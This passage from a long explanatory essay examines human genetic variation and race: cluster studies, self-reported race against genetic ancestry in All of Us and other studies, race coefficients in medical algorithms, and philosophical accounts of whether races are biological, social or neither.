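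Edwards's result does not validate the traditional races either, because with enough genetic sites the method can separate almost any groups whose ancestors married mostly among themselves. Shen and Feldman cite a study that divided 2,039 British people into 17 genetic groups, and they point out that nobody thinks Britain has 17 races. Geneticists' ability to tell two groups apart is therefore weak evidence that the groups differ in anything else that matters.

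The statement on the compact disc is true of averages. In the 0.6 and 0.4 example, two people from the same group differ at 48 of 100 sites on average, compared with 50 for two people chosen from the pooled groups. Edwards correctly objected that such statements ignore the combined pattern, but the averages are still that close.

### Clusters and gradients

In *Genetic Structure of Human Populations*, Rosenberg, Pritchard and colleagues (2002) examined 377 microsatellites in 1,056 people from 52 populations. Microsatellites are short stretches of DNA that repeat a different number of times in different people. Between 93% and 95% of the variation lay within populations, and 3–5% lay between major groups.

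They then gave the genetic data to a computer program without saying where anyone came from. The researchers choose the number of clusters, and the program estimates each cluster's allele frequencies and the share of each person's genome that comes from each cluster. When they chose six, five of the clusters in *Genetic structure of human populations* corresponded to major geographic regions: Africa, Europe with western and southern Asia, East Asia, Oceania and the Americas. The sixth consisted mainly of the Kalash, a small, isolated people in Pakistan. The same data thus produced both Lewontin's result and Edwards's.

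Some details count against reading the five regions as races. Hardly anyone considers the Kalash a race comparable to all Africans. The clusters also cut across the US federal categories. People from India and Japan both tick Asian, but a person from India falls mostly into the same cluster as people from Norway, who tick White, and people from Lebanon, who tick Middle Eastern or North African.

The clusters also depend on where researchers collect samples. If an allele's frequency rises steadily from 0.3 at one end of a road to 0.7 at the other, researchers who sample only the two ends will find two distinct groups, while those who sample every village along the road will find no boundary between groups. Serre and Pääbo (2004), in *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity Within and Among Continents*, argued that gaps in sampling had similarly produced clusters in the worldwide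 data. When they sampled individuals evenly around the globe, they found gradients in allele frequencies instead of separate clusters, and they saw no reason to assume major genetic breaks between continents.

However, uneven sampling does not fully explain the clusters. Genetic differences mostly build up gradually with distance, but they also jump slightly where oceans, deserts or mountain ranges have kept people apart, and a program that analyzes enough genetic sites can detect those jumps. Human genetic variation is therefore probably best described as gradients with small jumps. Distance accounts for most of the variation between continents, and people who live between the sampled populations often don't belong clearly to one cluster.

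### Are people more like members of their own group?

Despite the clusters, two members of the same group can be less alike genetically than two people from different groups. Witherspoon, Wooding and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic similarities within and between human populations*, measured how often this happens using ω (omega), the frequency with which a random pair from two different populations is more alike than a random pair from a single population. ω would be 50% if group membership made no difference, and 0% if people from the same population were always more alike.

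According to Novembre's summary, ω was about 20% with 100 sites, even though that many sites are enough to classify people accurately. With many thousands of sites and populations from distant regions, ω fell to zero. The 0.6 and 0.4 example shows the same pattern. In the table, a tie between two pairs counts as half.

| Independent sites compared | People assigned to the wrong group | How often a pair from different groups is more alike than a pair from the same group |
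|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 27% | 43% |
| 100 | 2% | 29% |
| 1,000 | Fewer than one in a billion | 4% |

Classification works with fewer sites because it compares a person with group averages, in which individual peculiarities cancel out. A comparison between two people includes the peculiarities of both, and with 100 sites these often outweigh the small difference between the groups.

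FST is also an unreliable guide to ω. *On the Apportionment of Population Structure* reports no overlap (ω = 0) between samples of Adygei, from the Caucasus, and Uygurs, from western China. It reports some overlap between Maya and Surui, two Native American peoples, although FST between them is four times as high.

At a single site, one group's members can differ more from each other, on average, than they do from another group. If an allele has a frequency of 0.6 in group A and 0.8 in group B, two random copies differ 48% of the time when both come from A, 44% when one comes from each group, and 32% when both come from B. This happens because A is more varied at this site and B's most common allele is also common in A. Liu, Ahsan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When is the allele-sharing dissimilarity between two populations exceeded* that this can't happen for both groups at the same site.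 A statement such as "people resemble their own group more" can therefore be true of one group and false of the other, depending on the site.

### Why skin colour is an outlier

The traits people notice are unrepresentative of the genome as a whole, so people from different continents often look more different than the low average would suggest. Novembre cites an estimate by the anthropologist John Relethford that 91% of the variation in skin colour lies between populations, almost the reverse of the figure for a typical genetic site.

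Natural selection explains why the main genes for pigmentation differ between populations far more than most genes do. Human populations separated fairly recently in evolutionary terms and have often interbred since, so at most sites their allele frequencies have diverged little by chance. Selection can change allele frequencies much faster. Strong ultraviolet light favoured dark skin near the equator, and weaker light favoured paler skin further away.

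People also based racial categories on these traits because they vary visibly between regions. Measuring human differences by skin colour is therefore circular, so Lewontin wanted data from blood. He wrote that people are finely attuned to the features they use to recognize each other, and that wild mice all look alike to us because they lack those features.

Like skin colour, the Duffy blood group is an exception. It varies so much between groups partly because a variant common in much of Africa protects against one kind of malaria. A low average FST therefore can't rule out a large difference at a particular medically important site. It does make such a difference unlikely at a site nobody knows anything about yet, and Novembre concludes that race is a poor proxy for a person's genotype (the alleles they carry) at any one site of interest.

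### From ancestry to traits

Accurate classification infers a person's group from their genome. An algorithm that uses race as an input has to infer something about the body from the group, and additional sites do not help with that in the same way. In the example, 100 sites are enough to identify a person's group 98% of the time, but someone who knows the group can guess the allele at any one site correctly only 60% of the time, however many other sites there are.

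Many medically important traits depend on a large number of sites. To test whether such traits differ between groups as clearly as the count of + alleles does, Edge and Rosenberg added a trait to Edwards's model. At each site, one allele raises the trait and the other lowers it, and all sites have equal effects. They assumed that selection had not acted on the trait, so the allele that raises it is equally likely to be more common in A or in B.

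Suppose that 100 sites with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 influence height. By chance, the height-raising allele might be more common in A at 55 sites and in B at the other 45. Members of A then have 55 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.4 = 51 height-raising alleles on average, and members of B have 49. A gap of 2 is typical for such a trait, and it is small compared with the standard deviation of 4.9 within each group. Guessing people's group from their height would be wrong about 42% of the time, slightly more often than guessing from a single site. Yet counting the alleles typical of A at the same 100 sites identifies the group almost perfectly.

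The group label therefore improves prediction only slightly. Without it, the best estimate for everyone is 50 height-raising alleles, with a typical error of 5.0. With it, the estimate is 51 for one group and 49 for the other, and the typical error falls to 4.9. The groups account for 4% of the variation in the trait, the same as the FST of each site. Edge and Rosenberg show that this share should be roughly the same however many sites affect the trait, because sites where the height-raising allele is more common in A mostly cancel out those where it is more common in B.

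Using real data, Witherspoon and colleagues similarly expect substantial overlap between populations in traits that a dozen or fewer sites control. They advise caution in using population labels in medicine.

The model assumes that genes completely determine the trait, but a difference in diet or pollution could push the groups' averages much further apart. It also assumes no selection, which can make groups differ greatly, as it has in skin colour. Novembre says that geneticists still don't know how far local selection has shaped most human traits. Behaviour is the most controversial case. Many geneticists expect negligible genetic differences between groups, while others think that some difference is more likely than not. The clusters would look much the same in both cases, so neither view follows from them.

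Justifying a race coefficient on genetic grounds therefore requires evidence about the DNA sites that affect the trait. Showing that a computer can infer people's ancestry from their DNA is not enough. Nor is showing that the groups' average trait values differ, since living conditions can also cause such a difference.

Comparing many diseases can help separate the effects of genes from those of living conditions. In a companion paper, *A General Model*, Edge and Rosenberg (2015) argue that genetic differences that arose without selection could well contribute to a gap between populations in a given disease, but should favour one population in some diseases and the other population in the rest. If ten genetically unrelated diseases were each equally likely to be more common in either of two groups, the chance of all ten being more common in the same group would be 1 in 512. So when one group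 has worse health across many unrelated conditions, its circumstances are a much more plausible explanation than its genes, although any single disease could still be an exception.

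## How closely does self-reported race match genetic ancestry?

An American's self-reported race is usually enough to guess which continent most of their ancestors came from. It is much less useful for estimating how their ancestry divides between continents, or which part of a continent their ancestors came from. Geneticists have reported both near-perfect agreement and substantial mismatch between race and ancestry, largely because they were asking these different questions.

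### How geneticists estimate ancestry

DNA carries no label for where it came from, so geneticists infer a person's ancestry by comparing their alleles with other people's.

Principal component analysis (PCA) places people on a map according to their genetic similarity. At each site, a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given allele. The first axis of the map is the weighted sum of these counts that spreads people out most, and each later axis is the sum that spreads them out most in a new direction. In the earlier example, where the number of + alleles averaged 60 in A and 40 in B, the first axis would be roughly that number. Someone with a parent from each group would have about 50 and land halfway between the groups. People with two sources of ancestry in varying proportions therefore form a line on the map, and people with three sources fill a triangle.

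Admixture models instead divide each genome into shares. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 0.8 in one source population and 0.2 in another, and a share *q* of someone's ancestry comes from the first. The chance that any one of that person's copies is this allele is:

0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)

If the person has such alleles in 1,300 of the 2,000 copies at 1,000 sites, the observed frequency is 0.65 and the best estimate of *q* is 75%, with a margin of about 2 percentage points. With only ten sites, the margin would be about 18 points. Most real sites differ less between populations than in this example, so researchers use hundreds of thousands of them.

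Both methods depend on a reference panel, a set of DNA samples from people with documented origins. PCA can arrange people without a panel, but researchers need people of known origin to label the regions of the plot. An admixture model usually takes each source's allele frequencies from the panel, so it can report ancestry only from sources in the panel. Panels also consist mostly of present-day people, who stand in for ancestors who lived centuries ago.

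Researchers have a lot of freedom in building a reference panel. Buonaiuto, Marsico and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the Biorepository and Integrative Genomics pediatric resource*, estimated ancestry for 13,152 patients in Tennessee, most of them children. Their panel represented East Asia with 145 Han Chinese people and the Indigenous Americas with 56 people. They also excluded anyone from the panel with less than 99% of their ancestry from a single group, which makes the reference groups look more distinct than the populations they came from.

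The choice of source populations can change how the same genome is described. The US research programme All of Us, which aims to collect health data and DNA from a million people, treats "Latino/admixed American" as a single source. The programme chose its six ancestry groups to correspond to participants' racial and ethnic groups (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024, *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program*). A Mexican American can therefore come out as almost entirely "Latino/admixed American". With European, African and Native American sources instead, the same person comes out as a mixture of two or three ancestries. Johnson and Pasaniuc (2024), in *Implications of self-identified race, ethnicity, and genetic ancestry on genetic association studies*, define an inferred ancestry group as directly dependent on the method and on who else is in the dataset.

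### The evidence for a close match

The best-known evidence for a close match comes from a study of high blood pressure. Tang, Quertermous and colleagues (2005), in *Genetic structure, self-identified race/ethnicity, and confounding in case-control association studies*, analysed 326 microsatellites in 3,636 people from 15 places in the United States and Taiwan. The participants had identified themselves as white, African American, East Asian or Hispanic. Genetic analysis produced four main clusters, and only five people (0.14%) fell into a cluster that did not match the group they had named. Members of the same group were genetically much alike even when they lived in different places.

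More recent data show similar results for broad labels. *A highly accurate risk factor-based XGBoost multiethnic model* (D'Antonio, Gonzalez Rivera and colleagues, 2025), a study of skin cancer, compared the ancestry labels of 232,282 All of Us participants with their self-reported race and ethnicity. Agreement was 98.5% for people labelled European, 98.1% for Latino/admixed American, 96.8% for East Asian, 95.1% for South Asian and 94.9% for African. It was lower for people labelled Middle Eastern, at 85.9%.

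However, the software could not assign 17,765 people (7.6%) to any of the six named groups. It labelled them "Other", and agreement there was only 12.5%. D'Antonio and colleagues' figures work out to about 97% agreement across the six named groups, or 91% when the Other group is included. Bick and colleagues reported 87.7% overall agreement in an almost identical set of genomes.

Self-reported race and genetic ancestry agree in All of Us partly because the programme chose ancestry groups to match the racial ones. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people's answers with clusters found in the genetic data. But their study had only four categories, with none for people of more than one race or for South Asian, Middle Eastern or Native American people. Because it included few people whose ancestry falls between the clusters, it would find few mismatches.

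### Shares and regions

Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, analysed about 2 million genetic variants in 230,016 unrelated participants and found gradients of genetic variation that cut across racial and ethnic categories. On a plot of the principal component analysis (PCA), Black participants fell along a line between the African and European reference samples. Hispanic participants filled almost the whole triangle between the African, European and Native American samples.

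Differences within groups accounted for 93.4% of the genetic variation. The average FST between groups was 0.042, less than half the roughly 0.1 typical of populations from different continents. This would be expected in a country where people from several continents have had children together for centuries.

Their estimates of average ancestry, with the standard deviation in brackets, were:

| Self-reported group | Main ancestries |
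|---|---|
| Black or African American | African 82.7% (10.9), European 14.3% (9.4) |
| White | European 90% (5.6), South Asian 8.4% (2.9) |
| Hispanic or Latino | European 50.0% (19.2), Native American 31.4% (22.6), African 13.5% (17.3) |
| Asian | East Asian 68.4% (42.8), South Asian 24.7% (38.0) |

The Asian category's average of 68% East Asian ancestry describes few of its members, because the category combines people whose ancestry is almost all East Asian with people whose ancestry is almost all South Asian. White participants have an average of 8.4% South Asian ancestry, which Gouveia and colleagues think reflects ancient migrations from the steppe that left similar alleles in Europe and South Asia. It does not mean that most White participants have a recent Indian ancestor.

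Averages also differed between states. Black participants averaged 85.6% African ancestry in South Carolina and 77.3% in California. Among Hispanic participants, African ancestry averaged 31.5% in New York, where many families came from the Caribbean, and 3.9% in New Mexico. Native American ancestry averaged 45.6% in California and 16.3% in Pennsylvania. If researchers fitted a coefficient for "Hispanic" in New York and used it in California, they would be applying it to a genetically different group.

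These state figures are rough because some states had very few participants and Americans often move between states, as Tesfaye Mersha, a geneticist at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, pointed out in Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry*. The reference panel can also create apparent regional differences. *Genetic Ancestry, Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity in African Americans and European Americans* compared men of the same race in North Carolina and Louisiana and found average differences of less than 3%. Such a difference could arise if Black residents of the two states have ancestors from different parts of Africa and the panel's only African population, the Yoruba of Nigeria, resembles one set of ancestors more than the other. The much larger differences among Hispanic participants are harder to attribute to these problems, and they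 fit the history of migration from Mexico and the Caribbean.

### Why both results are right

Tang and colleagues asked which of four genetic clusters a person belongs to. Black participants in All of Us have an average of 83% African ancestry, and nearly all have more than 50%. Only 483 of them, about 1%, had at least 50% European ancestry. Self-reported race is less accurate for estimating a person's exact share of African ancestry. Guessing 83% for every Black participant would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and for some people by more than 30.

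How closely self-reported race tracks ancestry also depends on who is being compared. Gouveia and colleagues' figures imply that it accounts for roughly 95% of the variation in African ancestry in a sample that is half Black and half White, because the two groups' averages are so far apart. It accounts for none of the variation in a sample of only Black patients, since they all reported the same race. A race coefficient gives every Black patient the same adjustment, whether their African ancestry is 60% or 95%. If the trait being adjusted for did rise with African ancestry, the adjustment would be too large for the patient with 60% and too small for the patient with 95%.

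Sorting people into categories by their shares of genetic ancestry requires a cut-off, and the result depends on where researchers set it. Buonaiuto and colleagues counted people as having a single ancestry if more than 85% of their genome came from one source, and they acknowledge that any such threshold is arbitrary. Theirs is close to the average share of African ancestry among Black Americans, so a woman with 86% African ancestry counts as African and her cousin with 84% counts as admixed, although both may report their race as Black. In their data, Black patients were split between these two categories, while the number of White patients was close to the number with European ancestry.

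Buonaiuto and colleagues also found half-siblings and first cousins whose records gave different races. In one pair of even closer relatives, both recorded as White, the software classified one as African and the other as a mixture of African and European. Relatives can identify differently, but some of these discrepancies may be clerical errors. Hospital staff entered the answers from a drop-down list, and the researchers had to correct older records that were inaccurate or inappropriate.

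### How strict a match?

In *Integrating genetic ancestry into clinical care*, Prettyman, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) compared the race in patients' records at the University of California, San Francisco, with four estimates of each person's ancestry, and tested agreement at several levels of strictness. Two of the estimates came from commercial testing companies, which the study does not name, and the researchers calculated the other two from public reference panels.

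To compare the boxes patients ticked with their DNA results, the researchers treated a patient who ticked only White as 100% European, and one who ticked White and Asian as 50% European and 50% Asian. They then calculated the overlap by taking the smaller percentage for each ancestry and adding these together. If the second patient's DNA test showed 75% European and 25% Asian ancestry, the overlap would be 50% + 25% = 75%. The table gives the share of patients whose overlap reached each threshold.

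| Source of the ancestry estimate | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.6% |
| Second company | 94.8% | 90.7% | 80.0% |
| Researchers, 1000 Genomes panel | 93.4% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Researchers, 100,000 Genomes panel | 93.7% | 91.4% | 89.3% |

About three quarters of the patients were White, and they dominate these totals, which look like strong support for a close match apart from the first company's results. With the 100,000 Genomes panel, 97% of White patients and 88% of Asian patients reached the 90% threshold, but only two of nine Black patients did, and none of the 18 recorded as Hispanic or American Indian. These last groups are too small to give reliable percentages, but the direction fits Gouveia and colleagues' results. The threshold tests whether someone's ancestry is unmixed as much as whether they reported the right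 race. If Black Americans average 83% African ancestry, many will miss a 90% threshold even when the measurement is perfect.

The results for the 18 Hispanic and American Indian patients also varied with the source of the ancestry estimate, even though their DNA was the same. At the 50% threshold, ten matched according to the second company and none according to the researchers' calculation from the 1000 Genomes panel.

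The two companies' ancestry estimates differed from each other more than most of the estimates differed from self-reported race. On average, their results for the same person overlapped by 58%, and at least one person's results did not overlap at all. The first company estimated that none of 326 White patients had at least 75% European ancestry, whereas the researchers calculated that about 95% of White patients had more than 90%. This gap probably comes from how the company defines its regions, or from how the researchers grouped its finer regions into five broad ones, rather than from the patients' genomes. The companies' results were inconsistent even though both used the public 1000 Genomes panel. A clinic that used ancestry in a formula would need to specify which test it meant.

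### The All of Us plot

A dispute in 2024 showed how much a plot can affect how closely self-reported race seems to match genetic ancestry. Bick and colleagues announced the release of 245,388 genomes in *Nature* and included a plot that coloured each participant by self-reported race. The colours seemed to form separate clusters.

The plot uses UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). PCA had given each person a position on 16 axes, too many to plot directly. UMAP reduces these to two dimensions and is designed to keep each person close to their nearest neighbours. It gives much less weight to distances between people who are far apart, so the gaps between clusters, and the clusters' shapes and sizes, can't be read as amounts of genetic difference. UMAP can also exaggerate separation and produce patterns that aren't in the data.

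The choice between PCA and UMAP matters particularly for people of mixed ancestry. A child of parents from two groups has, on average, allele frequencies halfway between those of the groups. PCA preserves that midpoint because each of its coordinates is a weighted sum of allele counts. UMAP might not preserve it, and may place the child in one group's cluster or the other's.

In *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024), Ewan Birney, deputy director-general of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said that many people would take such figures as support for the view that race and genetics are closely aligned. "And then they build castles in the air from all this," he said. Alexander Bick conceded that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis. *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (Simply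 Statistics, 2024) used the figure as an example of a common problem in biology, reading meaning into the distances and shapes that UMAP produces.

The critics were right about the plot, but it did not affect the agreement between ancestry labels and self-reported race, because Bick and colleagues assigned the labels from the 16 PCA axes. Most people can tick a box that matches their main ancestry even though the population forms gradients, so Live Science went too far when it wrote that Gouveia and colleagues, working with the same programme's data, "found the opposite".

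A PCA plot can also understate how distinct groups are. It usually shows two axes at a time, and groups that overlap on those two may be well apart on another. In D'Antonio and colleagues' analysis, the first axis separated people of African ancestry from the rest and the second separated East Asians from Europeans, but South Asians stood out only on the fourth. Gouveia and colleagues acknowledge that the axes depend on who is in the sample.

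### Replacing race with ancestry

If race is an imprecise measure of ancestry, an obvious remedy is to measure ancestry directly. UCSF's *Genetic diversity is a factor in health, Black geneticists insist* describes a version of this proposal, which a group of Black geneticists published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in response to an earlier editorial that called for removing race from medical algorithms altogether. The geneticists wanted to replace race, where there is evidence, with genetics and social determinants of health (the living conditions that affect it).

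Ancestry has clear advantages over race in research that looks for disease genes. Suppose a harmless allele is more common in people with more West African ancestry, and those people more often live beside busy roads, which raises their risk of asthma. Researchers who ignored ancestry would find an association between the allele and asthma, even though the allele doesn't cause it. Adjusting for race would remove part of the error, but ancestry also varies among people who report the same race, and their exposure to traffic may too. Adjusting for positions on the PCA axes compares people whose ancestry is more alike. For this reason, Gouveia and colleagues advise against using race as a proxy for ancestry in genetic studies.

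Ancestry shares can also be useful for people who fit racial categories worst. Among participants whom the All of Us software labelled "Other", D'Antonio and colleagues found that skin cancer was more common in those with more European ancestry, a difference hidden by the single label. This held after they accounted for income, education, smoking and similar factors. Self-reported White race was also among the stronger predictors in the same model, so self-reported race still added information beyond ancestry.

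A single ancestry figure for each continent can still be too coarse. Gouveia and colleagues split African ancestry into regional components and tested each against body mass index (BMI). More West-Central African ancestry was associated with a higher BMI, and more East African ancestry with a lower one. A formula with one coefficient for "African ancestry" would average these opposite associations. In the United States, the average would mostly reflect West-Central Africa, where many enslaved people came from, and it could be wrong for a patient whose parents emigrated from Ethiopia.

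This difference is strong evidence against treating African ancestry as a single category, but it is less clear that genes cause it. Gouveia and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education, income, postcode, country of birth, race and ethnicity. Associations between ancestry and the traits they studied generally weakened as they added such factors, and better measures of diet or neighbourhood might weaken them further. They also examined polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The scores for BMI rose with West-Central African ancestry, which supports a genetic contribution there. They fell with East African ancestry, but that could easily have been chance.

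An ancestry coefficient, like a race coefficient, can include the effects of living conditions. In and around Memphis, Buonaiuto and colleagues measured how separately people of different ancestries live, on a scale from 0 (evenly mixed) to 1 (completely separate), and found a value of 0.67 for people of European and African ancestry. They also found three suburban areas where about 20% of patients had asthma, compared with 12.8% overall. When ancestry and address are so closely linked, the ancestry coefficient in a model that leaves out address will include some of the effects of address. People might still trust it more than a race coefficient because it came from a DNA test.

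Prettyman and colleagues make the general point that ancestry is itself a proxy and can share the limitations of race. Of the 166 patients in their study who answered a survey after seeing their results, 52% expected ancestry reports to be used to discriminate between groups, and only 39% agreed that the reports should be in medical records.

For a trait that depends mainly on one known variant, it makes more sense to test for the variant than to infer it from ancestry. The Duffy variant common in much of Africa is associated with lower white blood cell counts, which a doctor might mistake for a sign of illness. In All of Us, its frequency is 82% among people labelled African and less than 1% among those labelled European. If people inherit their two copies independently, about 67% of the African group (0.82 × 0.82) have two copies of the variant, so a rule that assumed everyone in the group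 had two would be wrong for about a third of them. A laboratory that has read enough of someone's DNA to estimate their ancestry can usually check for the variant directly.

Once the variant is known, ancestry often adds little information. Johnson and Pasaniuc cite a large international comparison in which only 3% of the DNA sites associated with disease had clearly different effects in people of different ancestries. In another study, of about 50,000 people of non-European descent, the figure was 23%. Ancestry is more useful for traits that depend on thousands of variants, many of them unknown. For example, researchers have built most polygenic scores from the DNA of Europeans, and these scores predict poorly for other people.

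Ancestry also can't replace the information that race provides about how people live. Gouveia and colleagues found that adding race, ethnicity and country of birth improved their models of BMI and height, even when the models already included ancestry, income, education and the first three digits of the postcode. They attribute the improvement to environmental effects that the other variables missed, and recommend measuring those effects directly where the data exist.

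## Is race biological, social or neither?

Self-reported race carries some information about ancestry and living conditions, but this does not settle what a race is. Philosophers disagree about that less than the words "biological" and "social" suggest. The traditional view, which they call racial naturalism, was that humanity divides into a few groups, each with an inherited nature that all its members and nobody else share, and that this nature explains their character and abilities as well as their looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*, philosophers and scientists now agree that no such groups exist. They still disagree about whether "race" refers to something else.

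### Races as biological groups

Philosophers who think races are biological no longer expect sharp boundaries between them. Requiring sharp boundaries would rule out species too. Philip Kitcher points out that no genetic feature separates one species of mosquito from another, and biologists tell species apart mainly by which animals breed together.

Robin Andreasen defines races as lineages, sequences of breeding populations that share a common origin. They formed as early humans spread out and lost contact, and they may be disappearing as people from different lineages have children together. The number of races depends on where a researcher cuts the family tree. A cut at the most recent period of isolation gives nine, and a cut at the root gives one, since everyone's ancestors were African. The tree also conflicts with familiar categories by placing northeast Asians closer to Europeans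 than to southeast Asians. Andreasen replies that the US census has also used odd groupings, and once left Indians out of its Asian category. That is a fair criticism of the census, but her lineages still don't match what people mean when they report their race.

Kitcher suggests that US laws against mixed marriage may have isolated African Americans enough to make them a race that is "both biologically real and socially constructed". This race would not include Black Africans. The isolation was also far from complete, since most Black Americans have some European ancestry.

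Michael Hardimon proposes a much less demanding concept of race. He defines a minimal race as a group that differs from others in its pattern of visible features, shares an ancestry peculiar to it, and comes from a distinctive place. Hardimon (2012) rules out any assumption that such groups differ in intelligence or behaviour, or that all their members share some inner property. Another philosopher, Joshua Glasgow, objects that even this concept is too demanding, because human appearance varies gradually and doesn't fall into distinct groups. Even if Hardimon is right, doctors learn little from his concept, since groups that differ in skin and hair need not differ in their kidneys.

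Quayshawn Spencer's argument is the most relevant to algorithms because it concerns the racial categories people choose from on forms. In *Putting Races on the Ontological Map*, Winsberg reduces it to two premises, that human continental populations are real biological entities and that some races are human continental populations.

The first premise relies on the cluster studies, in which software set to find five clusters separated Africans, Eurasians, East Asians, Oceanians and Native Americans. Spencer (2019), in *How to Be a Biological Racial Realist*, counts something as biologically real if biologists in a sound research programme have good reason to use it to explain or predict what they observe, even if it is unimportant or depends on human interests. Critics reply that software set to find two or four clusters finds that many instead. Spencer answers that about 70% of studies with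 worldwide samples have reproduced the same five. This agreement is good evidence of a real pattern, though other ways of dividing people may be equally real.

Spencer borrows an idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam for the second premise. Most people who talk about DNA can't define it, and they rely on experts to settle what the word refers to. Spencer thinks Americans rely on OMB in the same way when they fill in a form. In focus groups for the Census Bureau, people could not agree on what race meant and asked for definitions so they could answer properly.

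He argues that OMB's own definitions can't settle the matter. Everyone descends from dark-skinned people in Africa, so everyone has the African origins that OMB's definition of Black requires. He concludes that the names are simply tags for five ancestry groups, which geneticists are best placed to describe. On this view race comes in degrees, so someone with 80% African and 20% European ancestry is both Black and White, in those proportions.

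### Do the census categories fit the clusters?

Spencer's theory is about OMB's 1997 list, which had five races (White, Black, Asian, American Indian and Pacific Islander) and treated Hispanic origin separately. These races seem to match the five clusters exactly, and Spencer also uses the clusters to classify groups that OMB left out. For example, OMB's definitions don't mention Australia, but Aboriginal Australians fall in the Oceanian cluster, so Spencer counts them as Pacific Islanders.

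South Asians are the clearest mismatch, because they tick "Asian" but fall mostly in the same cluster as Europeans, which would make them White. Spencer could say that OMB made a mistake about them. But OMB's intentions determine what "Asian" refers to under his second premise, and OMB clearly intended it to include people from the Indian subcontinent.

North Africans and Middle Easterners fitted OMB's 1997 list well. OMB classed them as White, they fall in the Eurasian cluster, and between 80% and 97% of Arab Americans ticked White in the 2000 census. In 2024 OMB gave them their own category, although their DNA had not changed. Spencer can reply that he described only the list in force when he wrote. But there are now seven categories and still five clusters, so the earlier match depended on an administrative decision that OMB was free to reverse.

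Hispanic people belong to several races on Spencer's account, and he argues that they tend to tick the one that matches their main ancestry. His evidence is a correlation of 0.86 across four groups:

| Group | Average European ancestry | Ticked only White in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban Americans | 73% | 85.4% |
| Puerto Ricans | 62% | 63.2% |
| Dominican Americans | 50% | 29.6% |
| Mexican Americans | 47% | 52.8% |

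With only four groups, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 14% of the time. The last two rows also weaken his argument. Dominican Americans have slightly more European ancestry than Mexican Americans but were much less likely to tick only White. This is probably because much of their other ancestry is African, and Americans have long treated visible African ancestry as enough to make someone Black. The share of European ancestry doesn't capture that social rule. Since 2024 Hispanic has been a category alongside the others, and no cluster corresponds to it.

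Spencer also points to how well ancestry predicts self-reported race. In a sample of 1,773 US college students who reported a single race, Guang Guo and colleagues predicted that race from the students' main ancestry with 98.8% accuracy. The full sample included four American Indians and no Pacific Islanders, so this effectively tested only three of the five races. More importantly, a social constructionist would expect the same result, because a society that sorts people by looks and descent will create categories that correlate with ancestry. The accuracy therefore can't show which of the two theories is right.

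Other critics focus on language. Jackson argues in *The Perils of Polysemy* that Spencer merges three settings in which Americans talk about race. Spencer has moved some way towards such critics. In *A More Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2019), he argues that every theory of what race is in the United States has been wrong, including his own, because Americans use the word in several ways and no single theory fits them all. Genetic populations would then be one of the things that "race" can mean.

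### Races as social groups

Social constructionists hold that races exist because people sort each other into them. Sally Haslanger (2019), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, compares race with slavery. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature because they could not run their own lives. He was wrong, but slaves did exist, because the laws and customs of the time let some people own others. The word "race" can likewise refer to something real even if an old theory of race is false, just as "cancer" still refers to a real disease although Hippocrates wrongly blamed it on an excess of black bile.

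Haslanger defines a race as a group that meets three conditions in a given society. First, people see or imagine its members as having bodily features that suggest ancestors from a certain region. Second, people in that society take those features to mark the members as suited to a higher or lower position. Third, being marked in this way helps to keep the members in that position. By this definition, a society without a racial hierarchy would have no races, although it could still have ethnic groups.

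Chike Jeffers accepts that racial hierarchy created races but denies that races would disappear if the hierarchy ended. He argues that being Black also means sharing in a culture, and that being Black includes joy as well as disadvantage. In *Cultural Constructionism*, he criticizes political accounts like Haslanger's for missing this. Two other constructionists include less in their definitions. Charles Mills groups people by ancestry and by superficial traits, such as skin colour, that a society associates with race. Paul Taylor holds that the word "race" refers to the people whom US society assigns to its racial categories.

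Ancestry is the hardest test for these views. Suppose everyone takes a woman for white because nobody knows that her grandmother was Black. By Haslanger's definition she seems to be white, since nobody sees or imagines any features that would mark her as Black. Many Americans would say that she is a Black woman passing as white, and that they had been mistaken about her race. Passing makes sense only if ancestry counts toward a person's race even when nobody knows about it.

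Haslanger admits that inheritance is a difficulty, because people inherit a social position only in a metaphorical sense. She replies that societies trace race through ancestry in different ways. Assigning a child of mixed parentage to the lower-status group is just the American custom, and someone who counts as Black in the United States may not count as Black in Brazil. This reply seems right, since the woman's ancestry would be the same in both countries and local rules would determine her race from it. But the example still fits Mills's version better than Haslanger's, because Mills includes ancestry in the definition.

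### Does the word refer to anything?

Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack held that races don't exist in any form. In their view, the word "race" could only refer to groups with a distinctive shared biology. Zack examines the possible physical bases for race (essences, geography, visible traits, genes and family trees) and finds that none produces the groups people call races. Defining races by genetic isolation would include groups nobody calls races, such as the Amish or Irish Protestants, and leave out Black and white Americans. Appiah and Zack concluded that people should stop using the concept.

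The cancer example is a good reply to this, because it shows that a word can stay in use after people reject the theory that came with it. Appiah has since softened his view and now accepts that racial labels work as social identities, in that people apply them to others, identify with them, and treat each other accordingly. He still thinks that a false belief about biology lies behind them. He and the constructionists now disagree mostly about whether to call these identities races.

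Glasgow instead defines races as large groups that have certain visible traits, such as skin colour, to a disproportionate extent. If everyone forgot about race overnight and all its social effects disappeared, people would look the same as before, so he thinks the races would still exist. He concludes that they aren't social, and that they aren't biologically real either, because biology doesn't support the divisions. The weakness of the thought experiment is that somebody has to decide which traits count and how much difference is enough. Societies have decided this differently, and people who had forgotten about race would have no reason to draw the lines where Americans do now.

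### What scientific bodies and the White House have said

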